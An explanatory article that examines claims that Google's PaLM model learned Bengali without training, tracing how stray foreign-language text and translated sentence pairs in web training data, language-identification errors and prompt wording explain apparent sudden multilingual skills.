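# Reports of sudden AI skill in languages with little training data, and how to check them

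## What was reported, and what "not trained on a language" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. It learns to do this by training on a very large collection of writing, usually with far more English than anything else. Most of the world's languages make up only a tiny share of such collections. Companies, journalists and researchers have nevertheless reported several times that a model suddenly gained a skill in one of these languages without anyone having taught it. The best-known report concerns PaLM, a model that Google announced in April 2022, and Bengali, the main language of Bangladesh. Such reports also matter outside linguistics, because if a model can learn a language without warning, it might learn a dangerous skill the same way.

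A report of this kind makes two claims. The origin claim is that a model has a skill in a language although its training included no data for that language. The shape claim is that the skill appeared abruptly, as models grew or as training went on. Either claim can be true without the other. A model might improve at translation in one jump after learning from thousands of translations that nobody knew were in its training data. Another model might learn to translate without any such data, but improve gradually. Checking the origin claim requires searching the training data, while checking the shape claim requires a series of measurements.

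### How developers train and prompt a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the collected text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, according to *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* by Narang and Chowdhery (2022). *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, by Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), reports that PaLM's pretraining data contained 780 billion tokens, half from social media conversations and about a quarter from web pages.

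Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For PaLM, this gives 6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹¹), or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which researchers can test later to find out what the model could do at each point.

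Researchers often call pretraining "unsupervised" because no person marks the right answers. The answers come from the text itself. If a page contains "peanut butter and jelly", the model learns to predict "jelly" from the words before it. A model whose pretraining data include Bengali web pages has therefore been trained on Bengali, through millions of such examples, even though nobody wrote them as exercises.

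Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training on data chosen for a particular task. A prompt is the text a user gives to a finished model, and it does not change the model's parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains only the request, while a few-shot prompt also contains some worked examples, which can affect the results a good deal. In *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), Google researchers and colleagues gave PaLM 250 school arithmetic problems that a professional had translated into Bengali. PaLM solved 34% of them with one worked example in the prompt and 46% with six.

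### The Bengali episode

Google itself first demonstrated the skill in May 2022, in the keynote that opened its developer conference. Its chief executive, Pichai (2022), described a prompt with two sample questions in Bengali, each answered in both Bengali and English. PaLM was then given new questions. It correctly named the national song of Bangladesh, which Pichai called "not that surprising because you would expect that content to exist in Bengali." It also answered, in Bengali, a question about popular pizza toppings in New York City, a subject on which there is presumably less Bengali writing. Pichai was impressed that "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Parallel text, which pairs sentences with their translations, is the usual training material for translation software. Pichai added that nobody had explicitly taught PaLM to answer questions or to translate.

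Eleven months later, on April 16, 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a much larger claim in a report on Google's work in AI. In the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the correspondent Scott Pelley says that one Google program "adapted, on its own" after a prompt in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know." James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then says that with "very few amounts of prompting in Bengali" the program "can now translate all of Bengali." On Twitter, *60 Minutes* wrote that the program had spoken "in a foreign language it was never trained to know."

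In the transcript, Pelley says that the training data lacked Bengali, but no Google executive does. Manyika's words come straight after Pelley's and sound like a confirmation, and other outlets soon conflated the two. Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* attributed Pelley's line to Pichai. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, said Manyika had admitted that the program had somehow learned a language outside its training. There was also confusion about which program was meant, since much of the broadcast was about Bard, Google's chatbot. A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the passage on Bengali concerned PaLM.

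Objections came within a day. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had earlier co-led Google's AI ethics team, looked into the *60 Minutes* tweet and concluded that "it appears to be a lie" (Mitchell, 2023). She cited Google's own paper on PaLM, whose datasheet (a description of the training data) lists Bengali. In further tweets quoted by BuzzFeed News, she argued that a model trained on Bengali will "quite easily slide into what it knows of Bengali" when prompted in Bengali, which would mean the prompt brought out a skill the model already had.

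Emily M. Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, objected that Manyika's sentence did not mention the Bengali text in the training data. Bender also told BuzzFeed News that "all of Bengali" was an "unscoped, unsubstantiated claim." *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes* (Bjarnason, 2023) quotes Bender's explanation for the general astonishment from a blog post on the broadcast: for anyone who creates ignorance about the training data, "of course system performance will be surprising."

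In response, Google spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said PaLM had learned "basic sentence completion" in many languages, including Bengali, but Google had not trained it to translate, answer questions, or carry information from one language to another while answering. PaLM had "learned" these abilities "on its own", according to Post.

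### How much Bengali PaLM's training data held

The PaLM paper puts Bengali at 0.026% of the training data, according to BuzzFeed News. Of 780 billion tokens, that is

780,000,000,000 × 0.00026 ≈ 203 million tokens.

Fox News gave 0.006%, also attributing it to the datasheet. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* has the same figure in its table of PaLM's languages, so it may not be a slip. That share would be about 47 million tokens. The higher figure of 0.025% looks more likely, because it matches the raw count of roughly 194 million tokens that The Daily Beast took from the datasheet. None of these sources explains the fourfold gap.

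Either number is a tiny share of the training data but still a lot of text. Bengali uses more tokens than English for the same content. The worked examples in the arithmetic study averaged 173 tokens in Bengali and 95 in English. At that ratio, 203 million Bengali tokens hold about as much as 111 million English ones. At the usual rate of three English words to four tokens, that is about 800 novels of 100,000 words each. The lower figure would still be nearly 200 novels. Bengali was a low-resource language for PaLM, meaning one with little digital text available for training, but it was far from an unseen language, meaning one with no text in the training data at all.

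### Three meanings of "not trained on"

Much of the quarrel came from a phrase that the parties used in different senses. To say that developers did not train a model on Bengali may mean that the training data held

- no text in Bengali,
- no parallel text, so that Bengali and English both occurred but never a sentence beside its translation, or
- no examples of the task in Bengali, such as questions with their answers.

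Pelley's wording suggests that the training data contained no Bengali text, and in that sense the claim is false. Google's spokesperson said as much, and a year earlier Pichai had taken the presence of Bengali text for granted when he mentioned the national song. Some critics went further and said that a model could never respond in a language it wasn't trained on. The MIT researcher M. Alex O. Vasilescu, quoted by The Daily Beast, thought it impossible for an AI to respond in Bengali unless its training data contained Bengali or an overlapping language such as Assamese, Oriya or Hindi. That exception allows that a model might learn some of an unseen language from related ones. PaLM's Bengali doesn't test this possibility.

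Pichai claimed in 2022 that PaLM's training data contained no parallel text for Bengali, which is a more serious claim and not an absurd one. In the same keynote, he announced 24 new languages for Google Translate, which Google had added with a method that learns to translate a language "without ever seeing a direct translation of it". Mitchell (2024), in *Oversight of AI*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, doubted that PaLM's data were free of Bengali translations, arguing that developers generally lack a rigorous understanding of their training data. The doubt was justified, because Briakou and colleagues, two of them at Google, had by then found translated sentence pairs in PaLM's data for all 44 languages they examined, including Bengali.

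Post's reply defends only the claim about the task. It concedes that the training data included Bengali text and does not mention parallel text. Even on the task, it defends less than it may seem to, because "not trained to" translate or answer questions describes what the developers set out to do, not what the data contained. Many web pages contain quizzes, lists of frequently asked questions or phrasebooks, and a model that learns to continue such pages gets practice in answering and translating whether or not an engineer planned it. Mitchell warned the senators about a similar ambiguity in the claim that a model required "no data". A company may mean only that it used no fine-tuning data, and leave out the far larger pretraining data.

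The two sample questions in Pichai's demonstration came with answers in both languages, so PaLM's prompt contained two short pieces of parallel text. They did not change the model's parameters and do not count as training, but they did show it the task and the form of the answer. A report that a model did something it was not trained to do should mention what was in the prompt.

### What a test of "all of Bengali" would involve

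Bender also complained that nobody had said how Google tested the claim. Researchers measure a skill with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items and a fixed way of scoring them, so that they can compare models. A common benchmark for translation is FLORES-101, which has the same sentences from English Wikipedia in 101 languages. Software compares the model's translation with a human one. BLEU scores the overlap in words and short runs of words, while chrF scores the overlap in characters, so a translation that has the right word with the wrong ending loses less under chrF. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

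Briakou and colleagues tested PaLM's translation on 1,012 FLORES sentences. Their averages for 29 low-resource languages, including Bengali, give some support to Manyika's remark about "very few amounts of prompting". When PaLM translated out of English with no examples in the prompt, it wrote in the right language only 69% of the time and scored 28.3 chrF. With five examples, those figures rose to 100% and 47.4. The gain was much smaller for translation into English, from 30.9 to 35.4 BLEU. The examples therefore helped partly by making clear which language to write in, and a model that starts answering in the requested language can look as if it has just learned it.

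That is a real effect of a small prompt, but it is much less than "all of Bengali". An average over 29 languages can be good even if the score in one of them is poor. Encyclopedia sentences are also only one kind of writing, so a good score on them would not show how well PaLM handles a folk song, a court ruling or the dialect of Sylhet.

### Whether anything was sudden

The Bengali story contains no evidence that the skill arrived abruptly. To show that, researchers would have to give the same test to models of increasing size, or to successive checkpoints of one model, and find scores that stay low and then jump. The keynote and the broadcast each presented only a finished model, with no such series of scores. Manyika used the words "all of a sudden" to say that Google now had a research effort aimed at a thousand languages. People at Google discovered the skill suddenly, when they tried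 a few Bengali prompts, but PaLM may have had it for any length of time before that.

Bengali scores at several model sizes exist for arithmetic, but not for translation. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* compares three sizes of PaLM on the 250 school problems, with six worked examples in the prompt and the reasoning written out in the language of the question.

| Parameters | Solved in Bengali | Solved in English |
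|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.2% (8 problems) | 6.4% (16) |
| 62 billion | 13.6% (34) | 30.4% (76) |
| 540 billion | 46.0% (115) | 62.4% (156) |

The amount of training data in each language was the same for all three, so extra Bengali text cannot explain the rise. The paper calls multilingual reasoning an "emergent ability", a common term for a skill that small models lack and large ones have. Its reason is that neither PaLM nor the other model family tested solved many problems below a certain size.

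Three data points are too few to show a leap. Each model is about eight times the size of the one before, and scores could have risen steadily or suddenly between those sizes. English scores also rose over the same range, even though PaLM had plenty of English training data, so much of the improvement in Bengali probably came from getting better at arithmetic problems in general. But the Bengali score rose from 45% of the English score at 62 billion parameters to 74% at 540 billion, which suggests that the largest model also handled Bengali better.

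In the Senate testimony, Mitchell proposed experiments that would bear on both claims. Researchers would vary the training data under controlled conditions, record which data lead to which behaviour, and repeat this with progressively larger models.

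## Stray foreign-language text in training data

In 2019, four years before the *60 Minutes* broadcast, researchers at OpenAI had a similar surprise with French. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, presented GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well, after deliberately removing pages that were not in English.

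OpenAI tested GPT-2 on translation anyway. The prompt contained example pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence" and ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU into French, slightly worse than a program that swaps each word for its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 into English, better than several programs built to learn translation without parallel text, but below the best such program, which scored 33.5. The higher score into English makes sense because a model that writes good English needs only to recognise some French words to produce a passable English sentence.

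Radford and colleagues ran a language detector over GPT-2's training text and found 10 megabytes of French. At about six bytes per word, that is about 1.7 million words, or 17 novels. French made up 0.025% of the corpus, almost the same share as Bengali had in PaLM's data by the higher estimate. Earlier research on translation without parallel text had commonly used about 500 times as much French. GPT-2's corpus also had French phrases inside English articles, some with a translation beside them. One news report quoted a Canadian politician's French post and then explained it in English.

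### How foreign text passes an English filter

Removing foreign pages does not remove all foreign text, because a filter usually judges each page as a whole. Developers use language identification programs, which label each page with a language and a confidence score, and then choose a cut-off. For FineWeb, a large collection of English web text, they kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025, *FineWeb2*). About 40% of all pages in the crawl passed. An English recipe with a paragraph in Italian or a forum thread with a few replies in Spanish can pass such a filter. A higher cut-off would remove some of these pages but also discard real English, since identification programs often mistake slang and dialect for another language.

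As with PaLM's Bengali, a tiny share can still be a lot of text: 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens.

In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) measured how much foreign-language text six common English collections contain. They ran fastText, a widely used language identification program, on each line and counted the line as non-English if it chose another language with a confidence above 0.6. For C4, the largest collection, they labelled the first 50 million documents, about 14% of the total, and scaled up the result. They then read 200 of the flagged lines from each collection to check fastText's labels.

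| Collection | Size | Non-English tokens | Flagged lines with no foreign text, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (novels) | 4.2 GB | 322,000 | 28 |
| Stories (story-like web pages) | 31 GB | 682,000 | 77 |
| English Wikipedia | 11.8 GB | 983,000 | 25 |
| OpenWebText (imitation of GPT-2's corpus) | 38 GB | 18.6 million | 18 |
| CC-News (news sites) | 76 GB | 201 million | 6 |
| C4 (filtered web crawl) | 305 GB | 406 million | 4 |

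Foreign-language text makes up a tiny share of each dataset, from about 0.01% of Stories to 1.5% of CC-News. Wikipedia, which human editors maintain, has much less of it than the big web collections. C4 has the most in total, even though its makers used a classifier to exclude other languages.

Most of the false alarms occurred in the collections with low counts, where fastText misclassified snippets of dialogue and lines in dialect. The large counts are therefore more reliable. They may even be too low, because Blevins and Zettlemoyer checked only the flagged lines and would have missed a French phrase in a long line of English.

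The amount of a language that leaks into training data has little to do with how many people speak it. RoBERTa, an English model from Facebook, was trained on all of these collections except C4. The most common foreign language in its data was Albanian, with 42.5 million tokens, ahead of Spanish and German. Nearly all of the Albanian came from CC-News, and its inclusion was probably unintended. Bengali, which has far more speakers than Albanian, had 43,600 tokens.

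### Whether models learn from it

Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested three English models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5, in about 50 languages, and compared them with mBERT and XLM-R, which developers had deliberately trained on many languages. In one test, BERT and RoBERTa guessed hidden words in Wikipedia articles. The other test was part-of-speech tagging, or labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A small classifier learned the labels from examples in each language, using the English model's internal representation of the words, while the English model itself stayed unchanged.

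RoBERTa was much better than BERT at guessing foreign words. In tagging, it trailed XLM-R by 12.5 percentage points on average before fine-tuning on the task, but by only 2.65 points afterward. T5 even beat mBERT in German and Portuguese.

The averages don't show that some results were very poor. RoBERTa's training data had 37.8 million tokens of German, and labels based on the smaller version of the model were correct for 91% of German words, compared with 82% for a simple method that gives each word its most common label. Persian had about a thousandth as much text, 37,200 tokens. Labels based on the model were correct for only 68% of Persian words, far below the simple method's 92%.

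RoBERTa's performance across languages followed the amount of stray text in each language fairly closely. Blevins and Zettlemoyer measured this with rank correlation, whose strength runs from 0 (unrelated rankings) to 1 (a perfect match). The correlation between performance and the amount of text was 0.51 to 0.69, depending on the task and model size. The correlation between performance and the language's similarity to English in sentence structure was only 0.26 to 0.35.

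BERT and T5 fit this account less well. The correlation between BERT's performance and the amount of text was 0.26 to 0.37, and in tagging, similarity to English predicted performance about as well. For T5, the correlation with the amount of text was only 0.13, probably because of its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. T5's tokenizer substitutes a placeholder for characters missing from its vocabulary, and 39% of the tokens in Korean were placeholders. T5 scored 47% in Korean tagging and RoBERTa 68%, even though T5's data had at least 4.1 million tokens of Korean and RoBERTa's only 219,000. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer controlled for languages not written in the Latin alphabet, T5's correlation rose to 0.31.

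Even RoBERTa's figures are only correlations. Large amounts of Spanish and German leak into English collections, but both languages also share an alphabet and many words with English, and there are plenty of labelled sentences for training a tagger in them. Any of these could raise the scores. The direct test would be to retrain the models on purely English text and see whether their scores fall, and by how much. Blevins and Zettlemoyer called this the obvious next step but did not run the test, and they thought it nearly impossible to remove all the foreign text from a corpus that large.

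In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models from scratch to isolate the effect of bilingual documents. They found that translation depended critically on these documents, which made up less than 2% of the data. Performance on other tasks involving several languages hardly depended on them. Stray foreign-language text is therefore a strong candidate explanation when the reported skill is translation, and a weaker one for skills such as answering questions.

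There is also evidence that models can develop links between languages with almost no stray text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that had each learned one language from its own corpus. A language-identification program found at most 0.1% English in the main non-English corpora, yet the models represented sentences in similar patterns. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.78 for sentences paired with their translations and 0.17 for shuffled pairs. It stayed above the shuffled level even for models that had learned from only 5 or 10 megabytes, where 0.1% would be a few pages of English. Stray text therefore seems an unlikely explanation for the similar patterns, though these patterns do not mean that a model can write the other language.

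### Why identification programs fail for rare languages

All of these counts depend on language-identification programs, which are much less reliable for rare languages than their test scores suggest. Most of these programs are simple because they have to process billions of pages. FastText, for example, breaks a text into words and short runs of letters, then adds up how strongly each one points to each language.

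Much of the trouble is arithmetic. Suppose that a crawl contains a billion documents, of which 10,000 are in a certain rare language. The program finds 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest:

- correct hits: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500
- false hits: 999,990,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 100,000
- share of hits that are correct: 9,500 ÷ 109,500 ≈ 9%

In a test with equal amounts of text in 200 languages, 98% of the documents that the same program labels as the rare language would be labeled correctly. The program's error rates are no higher on the crawl, but a much smaller share of those labels is correct because the crawl has 100,000 times as many documents in other languages as in the rare one.

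An error rate of 0.01% is realistic. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language-identification programs, and GlotLID did best overall. In a comparison covering 1,351 languages, it wrongly flagged an average of 0.006% of text in other languages. In one covering 76 languages, the average was 0.1%. In the imaginary crawl, about 14% of the text GlotLID flagged would be correctly identified at the lower rate, and 1% at the higher.

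In *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), Caswell, Breiner and colleagues at Google used a program to search about 100 billion web documents for text in rare languages. They asked people who knew some of these languages, or close relatives of them, to judge samples of what the program had found. In the median language, 5.5% of the sentences were in the right language. Half of the supposed Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because the letter sequences in "essay" are common in Oromo. Most of the supposed Santali, a language of eastern India, was Bengali with a space after every letter. A larger neural classifier raised the median to 71.2%.

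Many such errors end up in public datasets. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to read up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language or bilingual collections. They found no correct lines in 15 collections, and fewer than half the lines were usable in 87. In mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, an average of 16% of each language's sentences were in the wrong language. Much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. Such problems had gone largely unreported because a few big languages dominate the datasets. When mC4's languages are weighted by size, the average error rate falls to 2.3%.

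These errors can make token counts too high or too low, and both affect the origin claim. A count of several thousand tokens in a rare language may be mostly junk. For instance, more than half of RoBERTa's 43,600 Bengali tokens come from BookCorpus, a collection of English novels, which could mean one unusual book or a labelling mistake. A count of zero may also be wrong, because a program with no label for a language may label its text as a related language, and a search for Bengali will miss spaced-out Bengali text.

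Newer programs cover far more languages but still make these mistakes. Penedo and colleagues used one of them, GlotLID, to build FineWeb2, a collection in more than 1,000 languages. They listed words typical of each language and found that in about a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained no words from that language's list. For some rare languages with a widespread relative, over 90% of the documents had been misidentified. Filtering with the word lists removed many of the misidentified documents. In 70% of the language collections that remained, most documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

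Programs that identify a text's language often learn rare languages from Bible translations, and then do badly on other kinds of writing. *ConLID* (Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2025) tested a standard program on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It scored 0.91 in languages with plenty of training text and 0.74 in those with little, on a scale where 1 means that it finds every text and flags nothing wrongly. A new training method raised the lower score by only 0.03. Ordinary web text is harder still. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had volunteers, mostly native speakers, label 373,000 lines of it in 109 languages. In the languages it covers, the program GlotLID scored 0.97 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 0.69 on these lines. Even 0.69 may overstate how well it handles web text, because the lines came from pages that existing programs had already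 recognised.

Using two programs and keeping only the labels they agree on reduces false hits, but it also discards good text. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, tried this after finding that half of the "Bosnian" in HPLT 3.0, another large web collection, was Serbian in the Latin alphabet. On a set of Twitter posts in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, their program and GlotLID never agreed on a correct label, so the combination identified none of the posts correctly. The paper also reports that HPLT held suspiciously little Bengali for a language with so many speakers. Developers who want clean training data may accept such losses, but they are a bigger problem for anyone checking an origin claim, because a model can still learn from text that an identification program misses.

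## Translated sentence pairs in ordinary web text

Web crawls collect translations that people publish on ordinary pages, such as a thesis summary that a university posts in two languages. A training set can therefore contain Bengali next to its English translation even if nobody deliberately added parallel text, and counting the Bengali does not show whether it does. In the 2022 keynote, Pichai claimed that PaLM's training set contained no such pairs. Google had not deliberately added any, but the web text could still have contained them.

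### Searching PaLM's training data

Briakou and colleagues searched PaLM's training data for such translations. PaLM processed this text in blocks of 2,048 tokens, and a block could hold several short documents or part of a long one. The researchers split the blocks at the boundaries between documents and called each piece an instance. They looked for translations only within an instance. PaLM never processed a sentence and its translation together if they were in different blocks.

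They first ran a program called CMX, which labels the language of every token. They counted an instance as bilingual if it had an unbroken run of at least ten English tokens and another of at least five tokens in one of 44 other languages. The English run had to be longer because CMX labels too many tokens as English. About 1.4% of the instances qualified.

Most bilingual text is not translation. The researchers read 100 of the English–French instances and found translations in only 20. Another 20 had a looser connection between the two languages, such as a French quotation with an English paraphrase. In 24, unrelated French and English texts shared a page. A further 21 cited French names or titles in an English text, and 10 contained conversations in which people switched languages. The remaining five were labelling errors.

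To find the translations automatically, the researchers split each bilingual instance into sentences and used LaBSE, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector (a long list of numbers). Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, whatever their language. The distance between two vectors u and v is

1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|),

which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For each sentence in the less common language, the researchers took the nearest sentence in the other language and kept the pair if the distance was below 0.6. They then discarded pairs in which one sentence was more than twice as long as the other, and pairs that a second program assigned to a single language.

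At least one translated pair appeared in 0.34% of instances. The paper reports over 30 million pairs in total, although the counts in its table of languages add up to about 28 million. French had the most pairs, with 6.6 million, and Gujarati had the fewest, with 5,333. Bengali had 43,046 pairs across 16,138 instances.

To check quality, the researchers trained a conventional translation program on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs. It scored 37.3 BLEU, while a program trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection scored 38.1. They did not repeat this check for Bengali, where the tools probably make more mistakes. On the other hand, the search missed translations of single words and short phrases, and translations between Bengali and languages other than English.

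Pichai's statement was therefore wrong. Even if nine in ten of the Bengali pairs were false matches, more than 4,000 would remain. Pichai may have meant that Google had not deliberately added translations, which is also how Briakou and colleagues describe PaLM's training.

The same is probably true of other models that learn from the web. Across the 44 languages, the number of instances with translations correlated strongly (0.94) with the number written in that language alone. For Bengali, there was one instance with a translation for every 51 in Bengali alone. The ratio ranged from one for every 22 in Lao to one for every 467 in Serbian. Developers who include a lot of text in a language should assume they have included translations too.

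Still, 43,046 pairs are not many to learn a language from. The smallest set the researchers used to train their French program had about 550,000. Finding translations in PaLM's data disproves what Pichai said about the data, but it does not show that PaLM needed them.

### Training without the translations

To find out, Briakou and colleagues trained new models, much smaller than PaLM, on text with the translations removed. The blocks containing translations made up 0.5% of the training text, and the researchers replaced them with other bilingual text to keep the total amount the same. The table gives average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian.

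| Parameters | Examples in the prompt | All data | Without translations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | none | 12.5 | 5.1 | 7.4 (59%) |
| 1 billion | five | 14.8 | 8.9 | 5.9 (40%) |
| 8 billion | none | 24.0 | 22.2 | 1.8 (8%) |
| 8 billion | five | 30.4 | 27.4 | 3.0 (10%) |

The small model lost more than half its score when it had no examples to go by. Removing the rest of the bilingual text lowered its score by only another 1.2 BLEU. The larger model lost much less. PaLM is 67 times the size of the larger model, so it might have lost even less, but results from two model sizes are too few to predict that.

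The experiment shows almost nothing about Bengali because the 1-billion-parameter models could barely translate it into English, scoring below 1 BLEU with or without the translations. Even the 8-billion-parameter model, when given no examples, averaged only 2.6 BLEU across the low-resource languages with all the data and 2.0 without the translations.

The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model after removing all the non-English text they could detect. It still averaged 17.3 BLEU translating from the four big languages into English without examples in the prompt. It scored 24.6 from Portuguese, slightly more than the model trained on everything. (The paper's five-example scores for this model are identical to those for the model that had lost only its bilingual text, which looks like a copying error.) The model could translate only from languages in the Latin alphabet, probably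 because of stray text and words shared with English. English would help a model much less with Bengali, which has its own script.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* describes a cleaner test. Its researchers trained twelve models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch, each on equal amounts of English and either German, Spanish or French. To find the bilingual pages, they first had fastText estimate how much of each document was in each language. If p is the share of one language and 1 − p the share of the other, the document's entropy is

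H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Entropy is zero for a page in one language and highest for an even mixture. The researchers set the threshold at 0.1, which a page reaches when about 2% of it is in the second language. This left 5% of the documents as candidates. They then checked these with Llama 3.3, a much larger language model, and confirmed that about 2% of all documents were bilingual.

Llama classified 72% of the bilingual documents as mixing languages without translating, as in a forum where people post in both, 14% as containing unrelated text in the two languages, and 14% as parallel, meaning that they contained translations. In the French data, many of the parallel documents were thesis summaries, dictionary entries and Airbnb listings. Parallel documents made up about 0.3% of all documents, close to the share of PaLM's training instances that contained translations.

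Models trained on all the documents averaged 22.3 BLEU over the six translation directions. Without the bilingual documents, the average fell to 9.8. Restoring only the parallel documents raised it to 20.2. Restoring only the mixed documents raised it to 12.4, even though there were five times as many of them. Most of the benefit came from text that says the same thing in both languages, though other documents containing both languages helped a little.

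The researchers then examined 1,000 translations from English into German. The model trained on all the data answered in German 87% of the time. The one trained without bilingual documents did so only 44% of the time, and otherwise mostly repeated the English. When it wrote German, it scored 7.7 BLEU, compared with 17.4 for the other model. It usually kept the general meaning but lost details, changing "kids" to "family" in one sentence and dropping "immediately" in another.

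### Wrong prompts and wrong languages

A model can also answer in the wrong language because of the prompt's wording. The usual translation prompt gives the English sentence after the label "English:" and ends with the target language's English name, such as "Bengali:". Briakou and colleagues read the translations in PaLM's data and noticed that web pages often label a translation with the language's own name for itself, as in "Français:". They tried such labels on the full PaLM model, without any examples in the prompt.

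Translation out of English improved from 31.1 to 45.0 chrF on average, and the share of answers in the right language rose from 69% to 97%. For Bengali, the score rose from 27.8 to 43.5 and the share from 66.5% to 99.5%. Most of that gain came from answering in Bengali at all. If answers in other languages score close to zero, the Bengali answers must have averaged about

- 27.8 ÷ 0.665 ≈ 42 with the English label
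- 43.5 ÷ 0.995 ≈ 44 with the Bengali label

so PaLM translated about equally well with either label, once it was writing in Bengali. The researchers' list of labels from the training data includes none in Bengali script, so PaLM had probably not learned the label from Bengali translations. A word in Bengali script may simply make more Bengali likely.

Two-letter language codes instead lowered the Bengali score to below 1. A tester who switched from codes to Bengali labels would therefore see the skill appear suddenly. With five worked examples in the prompt, the score was about 47 whether the label was in English or Bengali. Translation into English depended much less on the label, and native names lowered the average slightly, from 33.0 to 31.3 BLEU.

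### When in training the translations come

In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) tested whether it matters when in training a model sees translations. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on mostly English text, and added about 4.5 billion tokens of English sentences paired with their Chinese or Indonesian translations. Some models got these pairs at the start of training, some throughout and some at the end. Another model got the same sentences throughout, but with each Chinese or Indonesian sentence next to a random English one instead of its translation. The scores are in BLEU, with five examples in the prompt.

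| Translated pairs | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Broken up | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| At the start | 25.4 | 21.0 | 18.6 | 7.1 |
| Throughout | 31.8 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.5 |
| At the end | 41.5 | 39.1 | 32.6 | 15.2 |

Breaking up the pairs removed most of their benefit, although the model still learned from every sentence. The scores for pairs placed at the start of training come from the best checkpoint. By later checkpoints the model had lost the skill completely, because the pairs had run out and nearly all the text that followed was in English.

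The order of the sentences within a pair also mattered. Without examples in the prompt, a model whose added training pairs all put the English sentence first scored 44.2 BLEU from English to Indonesian but 0.07 from Indonesian to English, below the 1.5 scored by the model with no added pairs.

Translations don't always have to be side by side for a model to learn from them. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on English web documents and their machine translations into French. They treated each document as a separate text and never deliberately put one next to its translation. The model still reached 22.4 BLEU. However, unlike in an ordinary web crawl, half of the training data was a French translation of the other half. In the experiment by Qorib and colleagues, the broken-up pairs were only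 about 3% of the data.

Huang and colleagues also found that a different order worked best. They trained a model on documents joined to their translations for the first 100 billion tokens, then on separate documents for another 20 billion. It scored 34.0 BLEU, compared with 19.3 for a model trained only on separate documents. Here the early pairs still helped, perhaps because the later training contained as much French as English, which kept the model from forgetting French.

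When the documents stayed joined throughout, translation scores fluctuated sharply. The model translated better than the one with separate documents for the first 60 billion tokens, then fell to 0.24 BLEU at 80 billion and was back at 14.2 by 120 billion. Anyone who tested it only at 80 and 120 billion tokens would have reported a sudden new skill, although the model was recovering an old one. Its scores on tests of general language understanding did not collapse in this way.

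### Skills that depend less on translations

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* also tested skills other than translation, including answering a question in one language about a passage in another. When the models had to answer in the language of the question, removing the bilingual documents lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 30.4% to 27.5%. When they could take the answer from the passage, the share rose from 21.7% to 23.2%. Pichai's pizza question resembles the first task, since PaLM had to produce the answer in Bengali.

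Average scores for reasoning and for understanding a single language were nearly the same with and without the bilingual documents. Some of these results mean little because the models barely did better than guessing. On a German test of whether two sentences mean the same, they scored 51.9% with the documents and 52.0% without, while guessing would score about 50%. HellaSwag, in which models choose the most sensible of four ways to continue a text, is more informative. In French, they scored 38.0% with the documents and 38.5% without, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

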